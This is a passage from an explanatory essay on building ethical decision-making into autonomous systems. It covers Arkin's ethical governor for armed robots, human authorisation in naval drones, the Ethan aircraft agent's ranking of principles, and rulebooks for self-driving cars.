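Even at Level 4, the vehicle needs human confirmation in the waters where an enemy is most likely to jam the link. The study proposes compressing messages to help on a weak link, signing them digitally so the vehicle can reject forged orders, and keeping a shared ledger of them to reveal any that are missing. None of these measures can get permission to a vehicle whose link the enemy has jammed completely.

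### A governor that checks each attack

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave the machine a larger share of the decision. In the late 2000s, he and his colleagues built a prototype ethical governor for armed robots with US Army funding. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits.

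The governor stores each constraint as a logical condition with a description that people can read. Prohibitions from the laws of war sit in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without special two-key permission. A short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which may forbid attacks or require them. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor goes through these checks:

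1. A person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and the attack is militarily necessary.
2. The robot is certain enough about what the target is.
3. No prohibition applies. A single one blocks the attack.
4. At least one rule of engagement requires the attack. Otherwise the robot does not fire.
5. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected harm to civilians within the limit for that target.

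Arkin's team ran the governor in simulation. In one test, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported the reason.

In another test, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy, and the rules of engagement required the drone to attack it. The governor then searched for a point from which to release a weapon, using a table that gave the acceptable civilian harm for each level of the target's military necessity, from 1 to 5. The table allowed no harm at level 1, a low amount at level 2, and even a high amount at level 5. The governor found a point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

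No commander considered the taxi, because the people who filled in the table had already settled the conflict between destroying a convoy and sparing people nearby. The values they used for the test were invented. In the pirate mission, the commander has to order lethal force, so a person would at least have had the chance to ask who else was nearby.

### What a certainty threshold decides

The second check tests whether the robot is certain enough about its target. The robot's perception software gives each possible target a class, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty, λ. Before the mission, planners set a threshold, τ, for each class. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, though it can move to get a better view and repeat the check.

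This looks like a technical setting, but it already trades one kind of error against another. Suppose a drone will meet 100 hostile vehicles and 900 civilian ones, and that tests of its sensors predict these results:

| Threshold τ | Hostile vehicles attacked | Hostile vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 95 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 20 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 60 | 1 |

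Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 spares 36 civilian vehicles but lets 15 more hostile ones escape. Raising it again to 0.99 spares 8 more civilian vehicles but lets 40 more hostile ones escape. A planner who chooses 0.90 has therefore treated attacking one civilian vehicle as worse than missing about 0.4 hostile ones (15/36), but not as bad as missing 5 (40/8).

Some planners would refuse to sign the second half of that statement if they saw it written out, but the threshold commits them to it because it weighs one error against the other. A planner who wants a strict ranking, with no civilian vehicle ever at risk, would have to raise the threshold above 0.99. With sensors like these, the drone might then almost never fire.

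The right threshold also depends on where the drone flies. At a threshold of 0.90, the drone attacks 80% of the hostile vehicles it meets and 1% of the civilian ones. In the first area, 80 of the 89 vehicles it attacks, or 90%, are hostile. In an area with 10 hostile vehicles and 990 civilian ones, it would attack 8 hostile and about 10 civilian vehicles, so more than half of its attacks would be mistakes. Arkin lets planners set the threshold separately for each mission, which helps if they know roughly how many civilians to expect.

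A high certainty threshold also gives little protection against deception. An enemy can raise the robot's certainty that it has found a warship by making a hospital ship emit a warship's signals. The governor has a rule against attacking hospitals, but that rule applies only once the perception software has recognised one.

### Who can overrule the machine

Arkin paired the governor with a program called a responsibility advisor. Before the mission, it shows the operator the obligations and prohibitions that will apply to the robot's weapons. The operator must accept responsibility before the robot receives any authority to use lethal force.

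The operator can also overrule the governor during the mission, and needs no ethical justification to stop an attack that the governor has approved. But before ordering an attack that the governor has blocked, the operator must see the reasons for the block and explicitly accept responsibility, and a second person must also authorise the attack.

These rules make restraint easier than force, but they still require a lot of the operator. In the naval pirate mission, the vehicle does not attack if the commander says nothing, for example because they are busy or out of contact. Under Arkin's governor, an approved attack goes ahead if the operator says nothing.

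Even a person who does answer may not exercise much judgement. At a congressional hearing covered in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems can spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it does harm, and said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

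Her objection applies to the hospital ship. A commander who confirms a classification needs some evidence besides the vehicle's own conclusion. The Naval Postgraduate School sees an advantage in letting one ship direct vehicles in several places at once, but every extra vehicle leaves the commander less time to examine each request.

### US policy and how to measure readiness

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. A person need not approve every attack, so a commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area, the period and the type of target, and then leave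 the weapon to find targets within those limits. If the weapon cannot keep to the commander's intentions, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

The policy is under revision. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The update was due in early September, and in mid-September Military Times was still citing the 2023 requirement.

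The update is likely to cover definitions, among other subjects. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The difference matters for referring decisions to a commander. In the pirate mission, a person orders each use of lethal force, while a drone under Arkin's governor can attack without a further order, and a single loosely defined term could cover both.

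"Appropriate" judgement is hard to test without some measure of how difficult a mission is. *ASIMOV*, by DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes a programme to develop benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of a planned use of autonomy and the readiness of a particular system for that use. By December 2024, the agency had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). One went to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025).

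Keller writes in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the programme lasts 24 months, so work that began with those contracts would finish around the end of 2026. The drone benchmark of Diller and colleagues, which rates rain, fog and altitude, shows what a scale of ethical difficulty can look like. A scale for the hospital ship would also have to cover deception and the state of the link, because weather adds little to that mission's difficulty.

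The navy could use such scores to turn its four qualification levels into tests. The levels currently describe missions but include no required success rate. As with Arkin's threshold, someone would have to set the pass mark by deciding how many mistaken attacks in a thousand trials are acceptable.

### When nobody answers

Referring a decision to a commander works only if the reply arrives before the harm occurs. A pirate boat travelling at 25 knots covers three kilometres in just under four minutes. In that time the vehicle has to detect the boat, classify it and send a report, and the commander has to read the report, decide and get an order back to the vehicle. If the link drops for five minutes, the commander's decision comes too late.

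The Naval Postgraduate School allows the commander to get round this by authorising lethal force in advance, with the permission stored in the vehicle's memory. This keeps a person responsible, but the commander has to decide during planning and so approves an attack on boats that nobody has yet seen. The vehicle still has to decide whether the boats in front of it match the description, a judgement the pirate mission was supposed to leave to a person.

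When something unforeseen interrupts a phase of the mission, the study has the vehicle hold or await further instructions. It also warns that one missed message, perhaps one that carries a permission, can invalidate everything the vehicle does afterwards. If the vehicle has no stored permission and cannot reach a person, it does nothing, so its orders in effect rank avoiding a wrongful attack above protecting the merchant crew. An enemy who knows this can jam the link and board the ship.

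The study accepts that risk because force demands restraint. A vehicle that holds its fire can still receive permission to attack later, but nobody can undo an attack on a hospital ship. Directive 3000.09 reflects the same view by making ending an engagement one of the acceptable responses to trouble. If the only question is whether to shoot, and nobody is in immediate danger, wrongly waiting or aborting usually does less harm than wrongly shooting.

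Leaving the decision to a person is a less convincing answer when people are already under attack. The study mentions the destroyer USS Cole, which al-Qaeda bombed in Yemen on 12 October 2000 with a small boat full of explosives, killing 17 sailors. According to the study, the rules of engagement hindered the crew's response to the suspicious boat. A rule that makes a crew slower to fire would help in a case like the hospital ship, which was harmless despite looking hostile, but it would hurt when an attacker looks harmless, as this boat did.

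The study compares its method to mission command, the military practice of giving subordinates a purpose and letting them use their initiative when communications fail. A lieutenant who loses contact during the pirate attack can work out what the captain would want and do it. The vehicle has to stop at the checkpoint, so it lacks the discretion that makes mission command useful when contact is lost.

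Waiting for instructions can also lead to a death when no weapon is involved. Suppose the vehicle following the lifeboat loses contact with its ship while its fuel is running low, and someone in the lifeboat needs a surgeon. If the vehicle goes home, nobody is watching the boat, and if it holds its position to wait for instructions, the boat drifts away from it. Drifting at up to one knot in any direction, the boat could be anywhere in a circle of 113 square nautical miles after six hours, or 452 after twelve. The patient may die before searchers find the boat again.

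The planners could have prevented this, without knowing anything more about the emergency, by ordering the vehicle to switch on a beacon and follow the lifeboat until the fuel ran out. The navy would probably have lost the vehicle, but few commanders would need the details to agree that a person's life matters more.

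## An uncrewed aircraft that chooses the least unethical plan

An order to follow the lifeboat until the fuel runs out rests on a general judgement that a person's life matters more than the vehicle, but it covers only one foreseen emergency. People can also put that judgement in a ranking, give the ranking to the vehicle, and let it choose the manoeuvre when an emergency comes. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes how Ethan, the system that chooses among labelled flight plans, uses such a ranking for an uncrewed aircraft. Ethan's designers fix the ranking before take-off, and Ethan uses it to choose a plan in flight when none of the approved plans fits.

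The researchers, then at the University of Liverpool, had certification in mind. Regulators assume that a human pilot will break the rules of the air if that is the only way to save a life. They cannot assume this of a program, though they can examine a program far more closely than they can examine a pilot.

Arkin's governor blocks an attack if any prohibition applies. That works for an armed robot, which can always hold its fire, but an aircraft short of fuel has to come down somewhere. Ethan may therefore break an ethical principle if every alternative is worse.

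### Beliefs, goals and ready-made plans

Ethan is a belief-desire-intention agent, a kind of decision-making program based on philosophical accounts of how people plan. Its beliefs are stored statements, which may be incomplete or wrong, about the aircraft and its surroundings. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing, each with a list of remaining steps. Ordinary control software flies the aircraft.

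A programmer also gives the agent a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, some conditions and a list of steps. For example, an aircraft approaching head-on may trigger a plan that applies only when Ethan's aircraft is cruising. The steps are to request a route to the right, fly it, and wait briefly to see whether the danger has passed.

Dennis and colleagues assume that the plans in the library are ethical and obey the Rules of the Air, the legal code for pilots. Ethan uses its ethical ranking only if the library has no suitable plan or the plan it tried has not worked. It then sends its goal and a list of ethical principles to a separate route planner, which returns several routes and labels each with the principles it might break. Ethan flies the most ethical route. If that route fails, it tries the next one, without repeating any it has already used for the same goal.

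This keeps normal flight predictable, but Ethan does not check the ethics of approved plans in flight. If the standard right turn led towards a parachutist, the ranking would not prevent the turn, because Ethan would use the ranking only after the turn had failed.

### How Ethan compares two plans

Dennis and Fisher write an ethical principle as Eφ, where φ is a true-or-false statement such as "no person is harmed". Eφ means that the agent treats it as unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. They write an ethical policy as a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is the set of principles and ≥ is a total order that ranks them by how bad it is to break each one.

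Ethan's general policy has four principles. Harming people is the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. These principles are too abstract to apply directly, since moving ten metres left is harmless in the air but may kill someone on the ground. The designers therefore write a concrete policy for each context, meaning a phase of flight such as taxiing or landing. An entry E(c, φ, i) gives the context c, the principle φ as it applies there, and its rank i, where a higher number means a more serious violation.

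Let nᵢ(p) be the number of principles of rank i that plan p would break. Then:

- Plan p is more ethical than plan q if nᵢ(p) < nᵢ(q) at the highest rank i where the two numbers differ.
- If the numbers are the same at every rank, the plans are equally ethical.

So Ethan compares the gravest violations first and looks at lesser ones only to break a tie. (The published definition contains a slip: its first clause compares q's violations only with each other, a condition that no plan can meet. The worked examples fit the rule given here.)

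If each rank contains only one principle, designers could get the same choices with weighted penalties of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because each penalty is larger than the sum of all the lower ones.

*Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a 2021 set of slides by Dennis, describes the tie-break differently. If the worst violations are equally bad, the plan with more violations in total is worse. Suppose one landing endangers a glider pilot and breaks three minor flying rules, while another endangers a walker and a horse. If the pilot and the walker have the same rank, the original rule selects the first landing because it spares the horse. The slides' rule selects the second because it has two violations instead of four. Someone who approves a policy therefore has to know both which rule the program uses and how it ranks the principles.

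### Brake failure on the runway

The team took its three test emergencies from conversations with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail while it is lining up for take-off. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the right-hand side.

The policy for this phase of flight has four principles, from least to most serious: do not damage your own aircraft (1), do not hit airport hardware (2), do not hit people (3) and do not hit a crewed aircraft (4). Ethan discards its normal route to the runway and asks the planner for others. It gets three:

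1. Turning left might damage the aircraft and the runway lights, so it breaks principles of ranks 1 and 2.
2. Turning right might damage the aircraft and hit the staff member, which breaks ranks 1 and 3.
3. Going straight on might hit the crewed aircraft, which breaks rank 4.

Going straight has one violation at rank 4 and the turns have none, so Ethan rules out going straight. Turning right has one violation at rank 3 and turning left has none, so Ethan turns left.

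The choice depends on the ranking. Suppose an airport put its hardware above people because airliners need the lights to land safely at night. Ethan would then turn towards the staff member. A complete reversal of the ranking would send it into the crewed aircraft:

| Route | Ranks broken, original policy | Hardware above people | Whole ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 4, 3 |
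| Turn right | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Straight on | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **Ethan's choice** | **Turn left** | **Turn right** | **Straight on** |

The last column shows the ranking from the program that Dennis and colleagues printed for this emergency. The paper's text gives the ranks in the correct order and reports that the aircraft turned left, so the mistake is probably only in the printed code. In a real aircraft, the same mistake would make the program choose the worst route, even though its comparison rule worked correctly.

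### An intruder that matches every turn

In another emergency, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. Ethan turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The library has no other plan, so Ethan calls the planner.

The policy here gives rank 2 to breaking the turn-right rule or the 500-foot rule on low flying, rank 3 to hitting objects on the ground, and rank 4 to hitting an aircraft. The planner proposes three options. Turning left breaks only the turn-right rule. Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft. Making an emergency landing risks hitting an aircraft and objects on the ground, and also breaks the 500-foot rule.

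Ethan turns left, and the intruder matches the turn. The other two plans each have one violation at rank 4, so Ethan compares them at rank 3. The emergency landing has one violation there and returning to base has none, so the aircraft returns to base and escapes.

The ranking does not measure how likely a plan is to work. Suppose the two aircraft were six kilometres apart and closing at 200 metres per second, so that they would meet in 30 seconds. If Ethan needed ten seconds to try each manoeuvre and see the result, trying the right turn and then the left would leave only ten seconds. A pilot might have preferred to break a more serious rule earlier, while there was more time.

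### What the model checker proved

The team tested Ethan with a model checker that runs the program itself. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the checker uses a modified version of the software that runs Java programs, so the results apply to the actual code rather than a simplified description of it.

For the intruder emergency, the checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point and let each plan succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues proved four properties:

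- If the chosen plan breaks the turn-right rule, every untried plan breaks at least one of the four principles.
- If it breaks the 500-foot rule, every untried plan breaks that rule or risks a collision.
- If it risks hitting something on the ground, every untried plan risks that or hitting an aircraft.
- If it risks hitting an aircraft, so does every untried plan.

Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer and covered 54 states of the program.

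These properties do not cover the tie-break. If Ethan had made the emergency landing when it could have returned to base, all four would still have held, because returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft. The team noted that more properties of this kind could establish that Ethan always picks the most ethical plan.

Dennis and Slavkovik's *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* describes a later, more general test of the choice. Researchers replaced the emergency planner with a component that produced plans with arbitrary labels, and the checker went through every combination. It confirmed that Ethan broke a principle only when every other available plan was worse under the policy. The result is strong because it does not depend on anyone foreseeing a particular emergency. A naval reviewer has to approve a next step for each goal and report, whereas this proof covers any set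 of plans that the planner can label with the listed principles.

A proof about arbitrary labels cannot show that the ranking is sensible, so the team also tested specific situations. Dennis and Fisher describe an aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. It might have access to an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines or a field with people in it. The checker varied which of these were available and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft landed on the road only when no empty field was available.

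### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that Ethan's beliefs are correct. If the sensors on the runway miss the staff member, the planner will label the right turn only with damage to the aircraft. The right turn's worst violation then has rank 1 and the left turn's has rank 2, so Ethan turns right and hits the person. Every property the team proved still holds. Dennis and Slavkovik observe that researchers in machine ethics usually assume, without saying so, that a system has detailed information about its situation.

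The labels must also be correct. The team wrote the routes and labels for each emergency by hand instead of building a general planner, and the labels are incomplete. The runway has lights on both sides, but only the left turn has a label for hitting them. This makes no difference under the original policy, but if hardware ranked above people, the missing label would change the outcome. If the right turn had the label too, both turns would have one violation for the lights, the danger to the staff member would break the tie, and Ethan would turn left instead of right.

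In the intruder emergency, the planner labelled the left turn only as a breach of the turn-right rule. The intruder then matched the turn, so the manoeuvre also carried a risk of collision, which is a rank 4 violation. Labelling a route requires a prediction of what other people will do, and the proof covers only how Ethan uses that prediction. Ethan also depends on the planner to generate the best route, since Ethan can compare only the routes it receives.

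A related robot experiment shows how much a checked model can differ from the real world. In a 2015 study by Dennis and colleagues, a robot that put people's safety before its own tried to stop two people from walking into a hole. The researchers modelled this on a grid of 25 squares. They could not prove that nobody would fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. They proved that a person did not fall if the robot knew of the danger and had a safe path to that person, and they calculated that the first person never fell.

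An earlier experiment used small wheeled robots, two of which stood in for the people. The rescuer saved at least one "person" in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on noise and on which robot moved first. Dennis and Slavkovik attribute the gap between the calculated and measured results largely to differences between the model's environment and the real one.

Finally, someone has to get the ranking right. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) presents Dennis's view that even a system that reasons correctly needs its ethical knowledge checked separately, again using the smart home as its example.

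### Doubts about ranks and contexts

The team assumed that the aircraft is always in exactly one context and that the designers know all the contexts in advance. But an aircraft that runs low on fuel while an intruder approaches is in two contexts at once. The policy for low fuel gives rank 5 to hitting people and rank 4 to damaging critical infrastructure, such as power lines. The policy for avoiding an intruder gives rank 4 to hitting an aircraft. Each rank only orders outcomes within its own policy, so the shared rank of 4 does not mean that a mid-air collision is as bad as a broken power line.

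Together, the two policies form a preorder, a ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared. Dennis and colleagues recognised in their original paper that Ethan would need another way to choose within those pairs. For unfamiliar contexts, they suggested that a local computer, such as one at an airport, could send the aircraft a list of the concrete outcomes that would break its general principles there.

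In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues noted that Ethan relied on an outside source to supply a ranking for each context, but that nobody had explained how it would do so. Their system attaches a condition to each context and changes the ethical values when the condition holds. In a smart home, for example, poor visibility might count as −10 in the evening, when people need to see, and 0 at night, when they are asleep. If two contexts can apply together, any value that both set must be the same in each. Planners therefore have to remove the conflicts before the system runs, and the paper leaves conflicting contexts to future work.

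In 2018, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* had raised a more basic doubt about what a ranking should contain. Ethan treats hitting people and hitting aircraft as separate matters, although both concern safety. How designers divide such principles can change the result. If they split "do not hit people" into separate rules for staff, passengers and the public, a plan that endangers all three groups has three violations instead of one and may lose a tie-break it would otherwise have won.

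In 2018, Dennis and Fisher also questioned whether labels should include the severity and likelihood of a violation. Ethan's labels include neither. If the only choices are a large field with one walker at the far edge and an empty road beside vital infrastructure, Ethan chooses the road, even if the chance of hitting the walker is one in a million. Dennis and Fisher proposed that separate programs assess safety, privacy and other concerns, and that an "ethical arbiter" weigh their evidence. They did not claim that this solved the problems. They wrote that without an agreed theory of morality, a system that reasons from such features will probably be right most of the time at best.

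In 2024 Dennis and Fisher kept the total order in their definition. They want scenario tests for any approved policy, and they also considered systems that learn a user's priorities over time. Such a system could retest itself after each change and raise an alarm if the new priorities conflicted with standard cases. An aircraft that learned to rank runway lights above people would then fail the brake-failure test before it flew.

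### Priorities that users can change

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes a similar method for building explicit values into the development of AI models, and cites the work on Ethan as a forerunner. Its program also compares actions by counting violations at the highest priority and moving down until the counts differ. It keeps the ethical rules in a table, separate from the comparison code, so an institution can change its priorities without changing the program.

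Each row of the table lists a property, its priority and whether it is a hard rule. In the paper's example, protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. Suppose someone needs confidential information in an emergency. Disclosing it violates privacy, but withholding it causes serious harm, so the program discloses it without needing a separate exception for emergencies. If an institution raised the priority of privacy to 95, the program would withhold the information.

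Dennis and Perea del Olmo (2021), in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, had instead used a logic that states rules and their exceptions separately. This lets people write down exceptions they already have in mind, whereas a table of priorities also produces exceptions that nobody has considered.

If two actions have the same violations at every priority, Drechsler and Plump's program reports that the policy does not rank one above the other. A person can then choose, or the designers can add another property. For an aircraft, this would be most useful during planning, because the planner could settle the tie before take-off, when there is still time to ask someone. For example, if a planner ran the four landing sites through such a program with Dennis and Fisher's labels, the road and the field with power lines would tie, since both risk only damage to property.

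Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a total order may be too rigid and that later versions may need partial orders, thresholds, or priorities that depend on context. Their own table, which they offer only as an illustration, shows how easily an order can go wrong. Protecting life has the highest priority, but non-discrimination is a hard rule and protecting life is not. The program rejects any action that breaks a hard rule if another action does not, so it would endanger someone's life to avoid even slight discrimination. Marking the protection of life as a hard rule too would put life first again, but the problem is easy to miss until one works through a case in which the two rules conflict.

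## Ranking rules or weighing risks when a car plans its path

Ethan counts the principles a plan might break, without measuring how badly. Counting is too coarse for a car, which chooses among many slightly different paths several times a second. Most of those paths break some rule a little, perhaps by passing a cyclist too closely or touching a lane line. Engineers have two main ways to settle such trade-offs before the car drives. They can rank the rules and score how badly each path breaks them, or they can estimate the risk each path poses to each person and combine the risks using weights.

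### Rules with scores

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, set out the ranking method that the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. It has three parts:

- A realization x is a complete course of events, including the movements of the car and of everyone around it. Ξ is the set of all realizations.
- A rule is a function r: Ξ → ℝ≥0 that gives each realization a violation score. A score of 0 means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation.
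- A rulebook is a pair ⟨R, ≤⟩, where R is a finite set of rules and ≤ is a preorder that ranks them.

The choice of score matters most when the car has to break the rule. If the score is 1 for any speeding, slowing down after exceeding the limit does not improve it. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the greatest excess. These two scores can rank plans differently. With a limit of 45 km/h, four seconds at 65 km/h is better than ten seconds at 50 km/h if only time counts, but worse if the excess counts too (4 × 20 = 80 against 10 × 5 = 50). For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can.

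A naval mission plan can run out of permitted actions and abort. This cannot happen with a rulebook, because every path has a score and the car takes the least bad one.

In a preorder, designers can rank one rule above another, rank the two equally, or leave them uncompared. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some higher-ranking rule. If the designers put all the rules in a single line, as Ethan's designers do within each context, the ranking is strict.

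### Three paths past a parked vehicle

Suppose a parked vehicle blocks part of the car's lane. Four rules apply, adapted from an example by Censi and colleagues: do not get stuck behind an obstacle, keep at least a metre from obstacles, stay in the lane, and keep the path short. Getting stuck ranks as the worst violation and a long path as the least serious. The designers have left clearance and lane keeping uncompared. With invented scores, the car's options might look like this:

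| Path | Stuck | Clearance shortfall (m) | Distance over the line (m) | Length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Stop behind the vehicle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B. Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 50 |
| C. Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 51 |

Path B is worse than path A on clearance and length but better on the highest-ranking rule, so B is preferable. C is preferable to A for the same reason. The rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should take B or C. B is worse than C on clearance but better on lane keeping, and neither path does better on any rule ranked above those two. B is also a metre shorter, but length ranks too low to make up for the lost clearance.

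Censi and colleagues leave such gaps on purpose. They think public debate should settle the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability, and that manufacturers can decide the rest. A regulator might require cars not to block the road but have no preference about how they get past a parked van. The car can only take one path, though, so the manufacturer has to fill the gap before the car drives. The team's planner kept the car in its lane when they ranked lane keeping above clearance, and sent it across the line when they reversed the order.

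In a second experiment, two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moved towards the car at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not brake in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down before the collision. The team then split the collision rule in two, so that avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding those that someone else would cause. With this change, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was coming the wrong way, at a higher speed than when it swerved.

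This second rulebook protects the company from blame but leads to a harder crash. A regulator who read only the order of the rules, with "avoid collisions at fault" above "avoid other collisions", might approve it without noticing this trade-off.

### Adapting a rulebook to a place

Traffic laws in different countries have much in common, so Censi and colleagues want developers to start from a shared rulebook and adapt it. They allow three operations:

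1. Refining: developers rank one rule above another where the original left the two uncompared.
2. Merging: they combine two rules of equal rank into one score, for example a weighted sum.
3. Adding: they put a new rule below all the existing ones.

The team proved that if one path ranks strictly above another under the original rulebook, none of these operations reverses that order. A country could therefore set the priorities it cares about, and a manufacturer could add to them without undoing them.

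The proof covers new rules only when they are added at the bottom of the ranking, which is a limitation. If a town wants cars to keep off its tram tracks, a rule that ranks below passenger comfort will achieve little. If the town ranks the rule higher, some earlier choices may change, and someone has to check them again.

Weights are introduced when rules of equal rank are merged into a single score. In one of the team's examples, a car has to change lanes before a junction, but a stationary vehicle is in the way. Changing lanes late breaks one rule, and turning sharply breaks another of equal rank. The team multiplied the second rule's score by a constant and added it to the first, and the size of that constant determined the car's path. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a weighted score as a rulebook whose rules all have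 equal rank. Until someone chooses the constant, two paths can't be ranked against each other if each does better on a different rule.

In 2019 nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. The only part of the ranking they considered beyond dispute was that human safety comes first.

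### Relaxing the lowest rules first

A rulebook can compare two paths, but a planner also has to find good ones. Minimum-violation planning is the search for a path that breaks the rules as little as possible, in order of their rank. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, do this step by step:

1. The planner looks for a path that satisfies every rule and that the car is physically able to drive.
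2. If there is none, the planner relaxes the lowest-ranking group of rules and looks for a path that breaks them as little as possible.
3. If that fails too, it relaxes the second-lowest group alone, then the lowest two together, and so on upwards until it finds a path.

Three groups give eight combinations to try, including relaxing none of them. The method needs a set order for the groups, so it does not allow rules that have not been compared with each other.

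The team tested eight rules in three simulated situations involving parked cars, pedestrians and a moving vehicle in the next lane. In the first two, the planner only had to relax the lowest-ranked rule, a minimum speed, so that the car could slow down and keep its distance from everyone. In the third, a pedestrian had just got out of a parked car. The planner again relaxed only the minimum speed, but the car stopped behind the parked car and stayed there, because leaving the lane would have broken a higher-ranked rule.

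The planner had followed its ranking correctly, but Xiao and colleagues did not want a car that waits indefinitely behind a parked vehicle. They relaxed lane keeping as well, out of ranking order, and the car drove round. The fault was a missing rule, and their longer paper, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), proposed adding one about reaching the destination and ranking it above lane keeping. nuTonomy's rulebook already had a similar rule, against getting stuck.

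The longer paper also tested a car that knew only what its sensors detected within 20 metres, rather than everyone's movements in advance. This car was more cautious and stopped behind the parked vehicle even in the first situation. The team had to move the parked vehicle slightly to one side to compare the two versions. Each step took about 0.9 seconds to compute on a desktop machine, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 9 metres in that time. Researchers were still developing faster planners in 2026, as in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026).

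The same method can assess a path that another system or a person has chosen. The path fails if the planner can find a better one. In the first situation, a path drawn by hand broke only the minimum speed rule, with a score of 0.682. The planner found one that scored 0.539, so the hand-drawn path failed, as would a path that scored 0.540. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this test could reject too many acceptable paths and suggest a "provisional pass" for close cases.

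### Approximating a ranking with weights

Another way to apply a strict ranking is to optimise one rule at a time. The planner first minimises violation of the top rule, then minimises violation of the second without making the first worse, and so on. It can get stuck because it optimises the top rule before considering the others. A weighted sum avoids this by letting the planner reduce violations of all the rules at once, but it also allows trade-offs that the ranking forbids.

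Fixed weights can reproduce Ethan's ranking because its violations are all or nothing, but they cannot always do so when violations vary in degree. Suppose path P scores 0.02 on collisions and 0 on lane keeping, while path Q scores 0.01 on collisions and 1 on lane keeping. A strict ranking with collisions first selects Q. If the weight on collisions is 1 and the weight on lane keeping is w, P totals 0.02 and Q totals 0.01 + w, so the weighted sum selects Q only if w is below 0.01. If the collision scores differed by only 0.0001, w would have to be below 0.0001. Because this difference can be arbitrarily small, no fixed positive weight is small enough for every pair of paths.

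Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, a paper they have since revised, let the weights shrink while the planner is searching. At step k, the planner improves the sum

F(x, k) = r₀(x) + w₁(k)r₁(x) + w₂(k)r₂(x) + …,

where r₀ is the most important rule. As k grows, each weight becomes negligible compared with the one before it. For any two paths, the sum therefore agrees with the strict ranking from some step onwards. The team proved that the search approaches paths that no small change can improve, to a first approximation, on the top rule. That guarantee doesn't extend to the lower rules.

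If the weights shrink too quickly, the lower-ranked rules stop guiding the search before it has made much progress. In a simple problem with two rules and 10,000 random starting points, the search reached the best solution from only 2.5% of the starting points when the weights shrank fast, from 73.5% when they shrank more slowly, and from all of them with the slowest schedule.

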